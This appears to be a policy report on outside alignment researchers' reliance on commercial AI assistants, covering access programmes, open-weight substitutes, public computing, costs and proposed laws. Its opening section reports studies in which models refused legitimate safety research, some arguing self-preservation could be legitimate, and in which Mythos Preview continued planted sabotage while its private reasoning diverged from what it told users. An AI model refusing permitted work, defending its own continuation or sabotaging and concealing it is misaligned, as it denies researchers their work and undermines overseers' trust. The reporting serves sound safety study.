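A model may still refuse to help a researcher who has a valid account, stays within the contract, and triggers no filter. The researcher can see a *refusal* and respond to it, and might lose only an afternoon. *Sabotage*, in which the model appears to help while deliberately doing the work badly, could put a false result into a published paper.

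Souly and colleagues tested for both in four models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each model acted as a research assistant inside a frontier lab and received a task such as writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor. A second copy of Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user and the results of the assistant's commands.

The team varied the purpose of the research. Some tasks were ordinary, such as making a model better at mathematics, while others concerned safety, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report its users to the authorities without good reason. The team also varied the method, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether it was changing itself or another model.

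The researchers found no sabotage. An automatic grader flagged a few suspicious cases, but all those in the sample that people reviewed were false alarms. However, Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 frequently declined to help with the safety tasks, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

Overall, the models refused about as often when the research concerned another model as when it concerned them, so the results don't support the suspicion that they were protecting themselves. The purpose of the research affected refusals most. The models sometimes wrote that self-preservation could be legitimate, or that a model should be free to report wrongdoing. In other cases they wrote that people, not an AI system, should make changes to a model in use.

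The test itself caused some of the refusals. The model playing the user had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes made harmless tasks objectionable, once turning a project on mathematical performance into one on doing pupils' homework for them. When Souly and colleagues removed those instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often, but the early Opus 4.5 refused slightly more.

The team also had trouble in its own work. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text describing the test scenarios because the research involved deception. It also objected when a researcher asked Claude Code to edit transcripts to look like real use, so that models would not detect a test. Sonnet 4.5 complied after the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, but an early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the file. Both accounts are anecdotal, and the team calls such refusals rare,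 but they are among the few documented cases in which a commercial assistant blocked safety researchers. The explanation that persuaded Sonnet 4.5 in the second case could not have changed the decision of a separate filter.

By April 2026, refusals had almost disappeared in UK AISI's tests. *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never refused in 297 scenarios where models worked alone on complete tasks. Neither these models nor the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 sabotaged any research on their own initiative. If each scenario ran once, no sabotage in 297 attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 percent.

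In a new test, the researchers showed each model a work history in which an assistant had already begun to sabotage a project, then had the model continue from there. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4 percent, Opus 4.6 3 percent, and Opus 4.7 never. When the history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match what it told the user 65 percent of the time. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the figure was 5 to 8 percent.

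An outside researcher is unlikely to give an assistant a half-finished act of sabotage on purpose, but AISI points out that it could happen by accident if one agent takes over from another. The more general problem is that all the models could tell the tests from real use when asked, so their good behaviour may not carry over to a fellow's project. The tests also placed the models inside a lab, and someone working from a university account might get more refusals, or fewer.

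Fewer refusals are clearly good for productivity. Their effect on safety is harder to judge, because a model that helps with any research described as safety work would also help someone who was lying about it.

### What the access programmes give

The companies also help outside researchers, mostly with API credits. OpenAI offers up to $1,000 for work on topics that include alignment, interpretability and misuse. That would pay for only one run of the $560 experiment described earlier. OpenAI is particularly interested in supporting early-career researchers with little money, who may need the $1,000 to run a pilot study. For a technical fellow at MATS, the same amount is about two days of the maximum compute budget.

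OpenAI's timetable for granting credits suits universities better than fellowships. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and the credits can take another four weeks to arrive. A fellow who started in early July would have to wait for the September review and might get the credits after the fellowship had ended. The credits last a year and work only on publicly available models. They also belong to the institution named in the application, so a researcher who moves to another university has to apply again.

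Anthropic has a programme specifically for safety and alignment research. In 2024, applicants submitted their affiliation, links to their profiles and earlier research, and two or three sentences about their plans. This application takes ten minutes, but it favours people who already have something to link to. By 2025, Anthropic called the programme its External Researcher Access Program and described it as high-volume. It gives researchers free credits but no access to unreleased models.

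The larger offers are for scientists in general. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted places on a subscription plan for one year, with the larger allowance costing $15 a month. It also extended its science credits, worth up to $50,000 per project, beyond biology to other fields. University alignment groups may be able to use some of this support, but independent researchers probably have a weaker case for getting it.

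In all these programmes the company chooses who gets help. This is reasonable for a gift, but it could affect which research gets done, even if no one rejects a proposal for criticising the company. Like other reviewers, a company's staff will tend to favour questions they already find interesting. Researchers whose applications fail can still buy the same public models at the normal price, so the harm is limited to those who can't afford them.

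### An appeal and a safe harbour

The topics OpenAI wants to support with credits include misuse, red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and how models cope with hostile inputs. Recipients must still follow its usage policies, and the only remedy it mentions for someone who loses an account is an appeal. Anthropic does not exempt recipients of its science credits from its usage policy either.

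A safe harbour would protect researchers better. It is an advance commitment not to punish good-faith research that follows certain rules, such as reporting serious flaws privately before publishing them and not touching other customers' data. To be useful, it would have to cover both lawsuits and account suspensions. A promise not to sue does little for a fellow who has lost access in week eight, and a university's lawyers may still stop a project over the risk of a lawsuit even if the account is restored.

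The companies can fairly object that someone planning a cyberattack could also claim to be a researcher, so a safe harbour needs some way to check who people are. This seems practical, since Anthropic aims to verify independent security researchers in two days. Anthropic could presumably offer alignment researchers something similar, with rules written for experiments on models instead of tests of company networks.

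If the company vetted researchers itself, it would be choosing its own critics. A university consortium or a public body could vouch for them instead, and the company would agree to accept its decisions. The company would give up some control and sometimes have to tolerate a study it considered badly designed. It could keep the right to stop an experiment that was causing real harm, provided it explained why and someone else could review the decision.

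A safe harbour would not give researchers a right to access models that the company had retired or never released. It also would not help much if a government ordered the company to restrict access.

### Whether company tools bias the research

Researchers who depend on a company for credits, tools or permission might be less critical of it. There is apparently no documented case of a frontier lab using any of these to change the conclusions of an alignment paper. That is weak evidence of independence, because the most likely form of influence is a researcher deciding not to start a project, and nobody would hear about that decision.

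There is better evidence that unequal access affects what researchers find. Souly and colleagues also measured how often each model mentioned that it might be in a test. The early Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1 percent of cases when it reasoned before acting, and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3 percent. GPT-5 never did. But Anthropic had let the team read its models' full reasoning, and the team could not see GPT-5's. GPT-5 also wrote less while it worked, so it may have detected possible tests without the team seeing any sign of it. Souly and colleagues explain this clearly, but a reader who looked only at the chart would think that GPT-5 was the least likely of the four models to detect a test.

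In that case the more cooperative company looked worse. Other companies might conclude it is safer to reveal less, and comparisons between companies will tend to make the secretive ones look better than they are unless researchers correct for this.

A recipient's incentive to please the supplier varies a lot with the kind of support. A $1,000 grant that OpenAI will not renew gives the recipient little reason to please the company. Anthropic reviews applications for its science credits monthly, and a recipient may well want to apply again, since $50,000 could be most of a small project's budget. Pre-release access to a model probably matters more than either. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may wonder whether the company will invite it back, and this access is the main thing that distinguishes the evaluator from everyone else with an API account.

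The prospect of a job may be the strongest incentive. Anthropic says its fellows mostly use public APIs and open models, so they don't need the company's unusual tools. But many of them later join the company, and a fellow who hopes to do the same has more at stake than credits. Many other outside researchers would like to work at a lab, including some who have never accepted anything from one.

Some arrangements look bad but do little to compromise independence. OpenAI's gift of coding tools to MATS was worth less than 1 percent of what Coefficient Giving gave the programme in 2025. MATS could easily replace it, and fellows may not know where their subscriptions came from. MATS is right to disclose the gift, but readers have little reason to trust a fellow's paper less because of it.

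The best reply to these worries is that researchers have to examine a model before they can criticise it. AISI found the problems with Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave it the model before release. Even the hidden filter in Fable 5 became public because Anthropic had described it in the system card, and critics who read about it there got it changed within two days. A group that refused all help from the labs would have no obligations to them, but it could say less about the models that matter most.

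This reply works well for access that companies grant, but less well for access they refuse. Anthropic let AISI read its models' reasoning, but it could have refused. Cooperation also gives the company a say in what is published. Anthropic made redactions to METR's assessment, for example, though METR disclosed them so readers could take them into account.

Groups can reduce the incentives fairly easily. They can state in each paper what a company gave them and whether it saw the draft, or pay for their own API use when studying a supplier that also gives them credits. Most funded groups can afford to pay, and doing so means they don't owe the supplier a favour, though they are still subject to the same contract and filters as other customers.

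## Open-weight models, public computing and other substitutes

An outside group that lost its commercial assistants could download an open-weight model, ask a government for computing time, or hire an engineer. If it had lost only the newest models, it could also switch to older or smaller ones from the same companies. The less work it could still finish with the best of these substitutes, the more it depends on the assistants it lost.

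### Open-weight models as coding agents

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured its lag as the time since a commercial model on public sale first reached the same score on a benchmark index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, Kimi scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, while the leader, Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a group that lost its commercial assistants just before such a release would be further behind than one that lost them just after.

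Other measurements give longer lags, such as the four-month average on Epoch AI's capabilities index. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public benchmark, so the private figure may be a better estimate of the lag on code that no model has seen, such as a fellow's half-finished experiment. However, the comparison predates Kimi K3.1 Pro.

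The lag has shrunk most in coding. According to Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, it fell from 15 months to one or two on a coding index, while the average lag over 18 benchmarks stayed just under five months. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, can do many of the coding-agent tasks that companies pay Anthropic for. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot reports that its K3 series scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents on realistic command-line tasks.

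How well an open-weight model can replace a commercial assistant depends a great deal on the difficulty of the work. On SvelteBench, a small web-programming test, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, running on someone's own computer, tied with Claude Opus 5.5 at 93.3 percent. Dozens of models score above 90 percent, so the test is too easy to separate them. The best agent in Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in only 38.8 percent of its attempts at tasks from companies' private code. Most scripts for a twelve-week alignment project are probably closer in difficulty to the SvelteBench tasks, though a few large experimental frameworks are not.

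Open-weight models are weaker at hacking. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best of them on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, is 6 to 7 months behind. According to Maier, Moonshot also deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. A team repeating the study of agents attacking blockchain contracts would therefore lose more by switching to an open-weight model than one studying flattery would.

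### From months of lag to lost research

A researcher who switched to Kimi K3.1 Pro in early December would be working with tools roughly equivalent to those of early September. Alignment researchers finished many projects in September, but the researcher would lose whatever additional work December's tools allow, which could be a lot or almost nothing.

One way to express that difference is by the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. If that length doubles every *D* months and a model is *L* months behind, the better model can handle tasks longer by a factor of

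2^(*L*/*D*).

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of tasks closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Together, these estimates imply that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about half the time at tasks of around 12 hours, so a model 4.4 months behind it would do equally well at tasks of about 7 hours. A fellow who delegates tasks of an hour or two might hardly notice the difference, but one who leaves an agent running overnight would.

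The 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot gives a rough estimate of how much a three-month lag would slow research. The pilot compared Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months apart. If progress continued at that rate, the lag would make assisted work slower by a factor of 1.8^(3/4), or about 1.55. In the earlier example of a ten-week project, the assistant made six weeks of the work three times as fast. With the lag, it would make that work only about 1.9 times as fast. The project would then take 7.1 weeks instead of 6, which means about 16 percent less research done per week.

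This estimate is based on one engineering task and two models, and progress between those models was probably unusually fast. It is close to the 14 percent in the earlier illustration, and both figures are much smaller than the loss from having no assistant.

### Hosting, licences and Chinese developers

Kimi K3.1 Pro is free to download but expensive to run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision, or one byte each, so they take up 2.8 terabytes. A common data-centre GPU holds 80 gigabytes, so the parameters alone would fill 35 of them. The model also needs memory for the conversation, so a group would realistically rent 40, in five servers of eight. At the $1.86 per GPU-hour used earlier for A100s, that costs about $1,800 a day, which would use up MATS's monthly maximum for compute in nine days.

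A company that hosts the model for many customers can spread this cost. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot's price is also a quarter of GPT-6.2 Astra's, so if its discount for stored text is similar, the 100-step session that costs $10 on Astra would cost about $2.50. Renting 40 GPUs would be cheaper only if a group ran more than 700 such sessions a day.

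A group that buys access to an open-weight model from a host still depends on a commercial supplier, but if the host closed the group's account, the group could look for another host that serves the same model. Only Anthropic can authorise a new host for Claude.

Smaller models are cheaper to run privately. One server with eight GPUs has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about 500 billion parameters at 8 bits or nearly a trillion at 4 bits. A laptop or desktop is a last resort for agent work because it is slow. The small model on SvelteBench generated 9.1 tokens a second, so a session with 100,000 tokens of output would take about three hours, plus the time to process the input.

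Licences vary even between models from one developer. Epoch AI classes Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted but its earlier Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted. Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence, which a university's lawyers may want to read first. Tunguz (2026) reports that Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters from the American company Thinking Machines, has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use and modify the model for almost any purpose. Developers can release a model under a permissive licence without disclosing how they trained it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data. Researchers need more than the weights to trace a behaviour back to the data that caused it.

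The best open-weight models mostly come from China. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek among Kimi K3.1 Pro's rivals. Some universities, funders and government partners may forbid their staff to use Chinese models. The strongest American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, released on December 1, which Raschka puts 177 days behind. A group that had to avoid Chinese models would therefore go back to the tools of June instead of September. By the same arithmetic as before, it would lose about 31 percent of its output on the ten-week project instead of 16 percent.

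The security risk depends on how the group uses the model. Moonshot receives the group's prompts and results if the group uses its API, but not if the group runs Kimi on its own server without an internet connection. A privately hosted model could still have a hidden flaw that makes it write bad code in certain situations, but researchers already have to check what Claude writes, and many alignment teams have experience with untrusted models.

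Governments could also restrict open-weight models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A group that expects a future ban can keep a copy of the weights, but law-abiding institutions couldn't use it if the ban covered use. Developers could also stop publishing weights. The group would still have its existing model, but it would depend more on commercial models as they improved.

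### Older and smaller commercial models

If a supplier withdraws only its best model, the easiest substitute is its second-best one. When Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, researchers could switch to Opus 4.8 and keep the same program, account and instructions, without needing a server or a new contract.

A commercial model below the top tier isn't necessarily better than an open-weight one. In Epoch AI's figures from spring 2026, Anthropic's mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 152.6, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini scored 148.7. The margins of error overlap, so the main advantage of these commercial models was convenience. There is now little difference in price either, as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs the same per token as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

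Older models are a poor defence against the more serious losses of access. A researcher whose account is closed loses every model from that supplier, and suppliers eventually retire their old models. Older models would help most if a rule restricted only models above some level of ability.

### What governments offer

American researchers can apply to the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that provides computing time and other resources for AI research. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that it served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation committed $35 million over five years to an operations centre that will turn the pilot into a permanent service.

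*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as of January. Every user must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, which makes it hard for independent researchers to apply alone, though most of the resources are open to non-citizens. The programme's priorities include interpretability, security and trust, so much alignment research should qualify. Proposals are at most three pages long, and successful applicants hear within three months, then wait another one to three weeks for access. Start-up projects, which can use one system for up to three months, get a review within two weeks, so only that route is fast enough for someone on a twelve-week fellowship.

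NAIRR offers models as well as processors, but the models come from the same companies that sell the commercial assistants. According to UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026), researchers can get API credits for OpenAI and Anthropic, but the credits would be useless if those companies' assistants were unavailable. Donors can also pause their contributions, and by January Amazon, Google and Nvidia had paused their donations of cloud services. The federally funded machines are more dependable. One of them, DeltaAI in Illinois, has 456 H100 GPUs, and running Kimi K3.1 Pro would take about 9 percent of them.

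Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers time on two supercomputers, Isambard-AI and Zenith, but no money and no AI agent. Its Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours, to be used within three months, and aims to provide access about a month after the application. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, when demand exceeds supply, the funding agency chooses partly at random among suitable applications and favours newcomers. Applicants need an official email address and must be under contract to a UK organisation for longer than the project lasts, so this scheme also excludes most people who work alone.

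An award of 10,000 GPU-hours on Isambard is worth $18,600 at $1.86 per GPU-hour, or more given its newer chips. If each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 32 chips and use up the award in 312 hours, or 39 eight-hour days. A smaller model on eight chips could run for 1,250 hours, more than enough for the working days of a three-month project. But supercomputers usually run jobs from a queue, and a coding agent needs a model that answers immediately, so a group would have to arrange immediate access with the operators.

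Small and medium-sized British organisations can get up to 20,000 GPU-hours through a separate route, according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. The largest awards, of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours, are for scientific priorities such as nuclear fusion and medical research, and more broadly for AI-driven research. An alignment group might qualify as AI-driven research, but its case would be weaker than a fusion laboratory's.

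The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the most relevant of the public schemes because it specifically funds alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round awarded £27 million to 60 projects from more than 800 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged £450,000. Researchers in any country could apply, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that the institute would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation to administer the grant. Grants can cover salaries, including those of engineers.

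Recipients can also get cloud computing and API credits. Amazon contributed £5 million of cloud credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), and OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total funding. OpenAI is one of the companies that recipients might want to be independent of.

The Alignment Project is too slow to help in an emergency. The government announced the awards on February 20, 2026, more than five months after applications closed on September 10, 2025. UK AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small nonprofit would have to spend its own money first. The fund is now closed, and UK AISI says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

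### Renting the means to train open models

Groups that lose a company's fine-tuning service can train an open-weight model instead, without owning GPUs. Apollo used Tinker for this in the reward-seeking study. Researchers using Tinker supply the data and choose how to train, and Thinking Machines runs the training on its own processors.

Tinker is still a commercial service. Thinking Machines can change its price and terms, drop a base model or close an account, and a restriction on AI companies could apply to it too. But the base model is public, so if Thinking Machines withdrew the service, a team that still had its data and training code could repeat the work on rented GPUs or through an AIRR award, with some extra engineering. A team that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI can't repeat its work anywhere else. Hosted training of open models is therefore a good choice for studies that other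 people should be able to reproduce.

### The cost of one project

Engineers can do some of the work that assistants do. They can also explain the code they wrote, which helps when someone finds a strange result weeks later. But they take months to recruit, and the AI companies are competing for the same people.

To compare the options, suppose two fellows have a project that would take 20 weeks without an AI assistant, with 12 weeks spent on work that an assistant could speed up and 8 on reading, design and discussion. A commercial agent that makes the first part three times as fast cuts it to 4 weeks, which brings the total to 12 weeks. The other assumptions are listed below.

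- **Commercial agent:** Each fellow runs five 100-step sessions per working day on GPT-6.2 Astra, at $10 each.
- **Rented server:** An open-weight agent makes the work twice as fast, after a week of setup. It runs on eight A100s for eight hours per working day, at $1.86 per GPU-hour. That rate comes from a five-year reservation in 2024, so a short rental could cost more.
- **Added engineer:** Nobody uses AI. The engineer codes as fast as both fellows together and receives what MATS pays fellows on an extension, $7,680 a month.
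- **Extra time:** Each week beyond the twelfth costs two stipends at $6,400 a month. Computing for the experiments is the same in every case, so the table leaves it out.

| Arrangement | Time to finish | Agent, server or engineer | Extra stipends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial agent | 12 weeks | $6,000 | None | $6,000 |
| Open-weight agent on a rented server | 15 weeks | $8,900 | $8,900 | $17,800 |
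| Added engineer | 14 weeks | $24,800 | $5,900 | $30,700 |

The commercial agent is the cheapest option even at API prices. Two $200 subscriptions would reduce its cost to $1,200 if their usage limits allowed that much work. Matching its speed would take two engineers of this kind, at about $42,500. An experienced engineer could earn far more elsewhere than a MATS stipend, so the cost in the last row is probably too low.

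If the team paid a company to host Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have no server to set up. The project would take 14 weeks and cost about $1,750 in tokens, or $7,700 including the extra stipends. As long as hosts for open-weight models stay in business, losing Claude and GPT would delay this team by two weeks and add less than $2,000 to its token bill. Private servers mainly protect against losing the hosts as well.

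The deadline matters more to the fellows than the money. They have to present their results in week 12, so they would drop a control or test fewer models. They could recover some of the time by having the engineer use an open-weight agent too, if the programme could find an engineer quickly enough.

### Which projects can move

Interpretability research on open-weight models is among the easiest work to move off commercial assistants. The researchers already have the model they study, and their code is often short enough to read in full. They would need help with the scripts from a weaker agent, and computing power for the experiments, which NAIRR or AIRR could provide.

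Most mathematical theory work is also easy to move off commercial assistants, because it needs few processors and many theorists use assistants only lightly. Moving is harder for a theorist who gets the main ideas from the best commercial model, because a model three months behind might fail to find a proof even if it writes equally good code for routine experiments.

An open-weight model may even be better than a commercial one for sorting thousands of answers into categories. A team can keep the same copy for years and give it to anyone who wants to check the labels, whereas companies eventually retire their commercial models. The team would first have to compare a sample of the model's labels with human judgments, as it should with any grader.

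Large codebases written by commercial agents are much harder to move to another agent. The replacement has to understand thousands of lines of code that nobody on the team may know well, and models differ most on long tasks like this. A team can prepare by keeping the code small, writing tests, and occasionally asking an open-weight agent to make a change. If that agent fails, the team still has time to simplify the code before it needs the substitute.

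No substitute will help a team that is studying one company's model, such as a team studying deception in Claude. That team could keep analysing the transcripts it has already collected, but it would need Anthropic's permission to collect new ones.

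## Which proposed restrictions would reach outside researchers

A group that loses access to Claude can switch to an open-weight model, but a law could restrict both. In 2026, several members of Congress and some AI company leaders proposed ways to slow AI development or hold back particular models. Most of their proposals target a few large companies, so they would affect outside researchers mainly as customers. At least two would limit what anyone may do. Few of the proposals define AI-assisted research, and few if any explicitly exempt safety work.

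The proposals limit different things: the computing used for training, the research people may do or publish, the use of AI to do AI research, the release of strong models, or a lab's use of its own new models.

### Limits on training

The most detailed limits on training come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Its *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (individual arithmetic operations carried out by chips). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller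 ones would need neither.

Most outside projects are far below these limits. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at

6 × *N* × *D* FLOP,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. If the two fellows in the flattery project trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 20 million tokens, they would use about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the amount that needs approval. Even the reward-seeking study, with 144 trained models and 2.9 billion tokens in total, would have used only about 1.7 × 10²¹ FLOP if each model had 100 billion parameters.

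Groups that train models from scratch would have more trouble. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia on its 300 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, just over the lower limit. A university team that wanted to watch a behaviour emerge in a model of that size would have to apply first and could use only training methods the coalition had approved.

These figures count only new training. A rule that also counted the FLOP used to train the base model would forbid all fine-tuning of gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That would stop a good deal of alignment research, so how a law counts FLOP could matter more to outside groups than where it sets the limit.

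To detect secret training, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners use them. It would also ban concentrations of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The ban wouldn't affect a doctoral student with four GPUs, but many university clusters would come under inspection. A group that wanted to run Kimi K3.1 Pro privately would need about 40 H100s, so it would have to use a monitored facility.

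The agreement restricts training rather than use, so researchers could keep using the assistants they already had. But Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that once a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. By October 2026, METR was tentatively attributing most of the acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. An updated agreement might therefore also restrict the coding agents that outside researchers pay to use.

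The broadest bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on September 3, 2026, according to MeriTalk. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules in place. The ban would apply to any person or entity, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, includes no computing threshold, list of companies or exemption for safety research. A university group couldn't tell from the summary whether fine-tuning an open-weight model counts as "advanced AI development".

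Outside researchers could also lose their assistants under this bill, depending on how Congress defines the banned systems. The summary's definition covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". A prosecutor could plausibly argue that Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra already meet the summary's definition. Since the ban covers deployment, a team that tests Claude for deception could lose both its coding agent and the model it studies. The team would have a better chance of keeping them under the press release's wording.

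### Limits on research and publication

Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, because better methods make a limit on computing less effective. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take 10²², the level below which nobody needs approval, after about 4.2 years. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

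The restrictions would cover research that contributes to frontier AI or would make the agreement harder to verify. They would apply equally to work done by people and by agents, so the agreement would not need to define AI-assisted research. Scher and colleagues propose explicit exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Their main text has no such exception for alignment research, although one of their conditions for ending the halt is a strong alignment field that has been solving problems for years. They presumably expect most alignment research to continue, but researchers would need to know which parts could.

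Scher and colleagues discuss automated alignment research separately and are sceptical of it, because early systems might be unable to solve the hardest problems and might themselves be misaligned. These concerns are a good reason not to rely on AI to make a short pause sufficient. Scher and colleagues don't propose taking coding agents away from fellows, and their concerns give little reason to do so.

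Inspectors can't find forbidden research by counting chips, so the coalition would interview researchers, run whistleblower programmes and gather intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Many outside alignment researchers would be among them, since they fine-tune models and study how training works. They might have to explain their work to an inspector even if all of it was legal.

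A government could also allow research but restrict its publication. Scher and colleagues mention the precedent of the United States, which does this with some nuclear research. These limits would be easier to enforce, because a published paper is evidence of the breach. They would be especially hard on outside groups, which influence the labs' models mainly by publishing.

### Limits on AI doing AI research

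On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison quotes a later count of 1,324. The signers asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes.

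The letter is not binding, and its central request does not define "automated AI development". OpenAI endorsed the aim in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The company said the world might at some point need to slow down, and that it hoped to help develop the tools to do so with other labs and the open-source community.

Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan responded with the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation track "how AI systems autonomously research and develop subsequent AI models" (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Federal evaluators could ask labs how much of their AI development went ahead without human review. The bill contains no bans and concerns labs that have testing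 agreements with the government, so outside researchers would lose nothing.

Representative Ro Khanna has announced a much stronger bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), it would ban recursively self-improving models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves. The ban would also cover models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and independent auditors inside each frontier lab would report to it. University departments would have no such auditors, so the agency would have to learn of a breach there some other way, perhaps from the model's supplier.

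Some alignment researchers deliberately build models like these. A team might train a small model to evade shutdown to find out whether a monitor detects it. If Khanna's ban applied to every model rather than only those of the four companies, that experiment would need federal approval. The bill would also create criminal penalties for employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment, which red teams sometimes do as part of a test. The published account mentions no exemption for tests, and METR, MIRI and Palisade Research, all of which Khanna consulted, would have good reason to ask for clear wording.

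Another option is to limit how much computing a company can use for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for such caps over rules that block models with particular capabilities. Auditors can measure computing more easily than they can decide whether a research project was AI-assisted. An outside group also uses so little computing that a cap low enough to affect it would almost completely stop the labs' AI research.

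### Limits on release and orders to shut models down

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model's release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). With conditions this strict, the law would rarely delay outside researchers' access to a model.

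The draft would also directly give some outside researchers legal duties. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and test the labs' models periodically. If they found an imminent danger, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The labs could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. A nonprofit that registered might get better access to models in return, but it would depend on the companies for money if nobody else paid.

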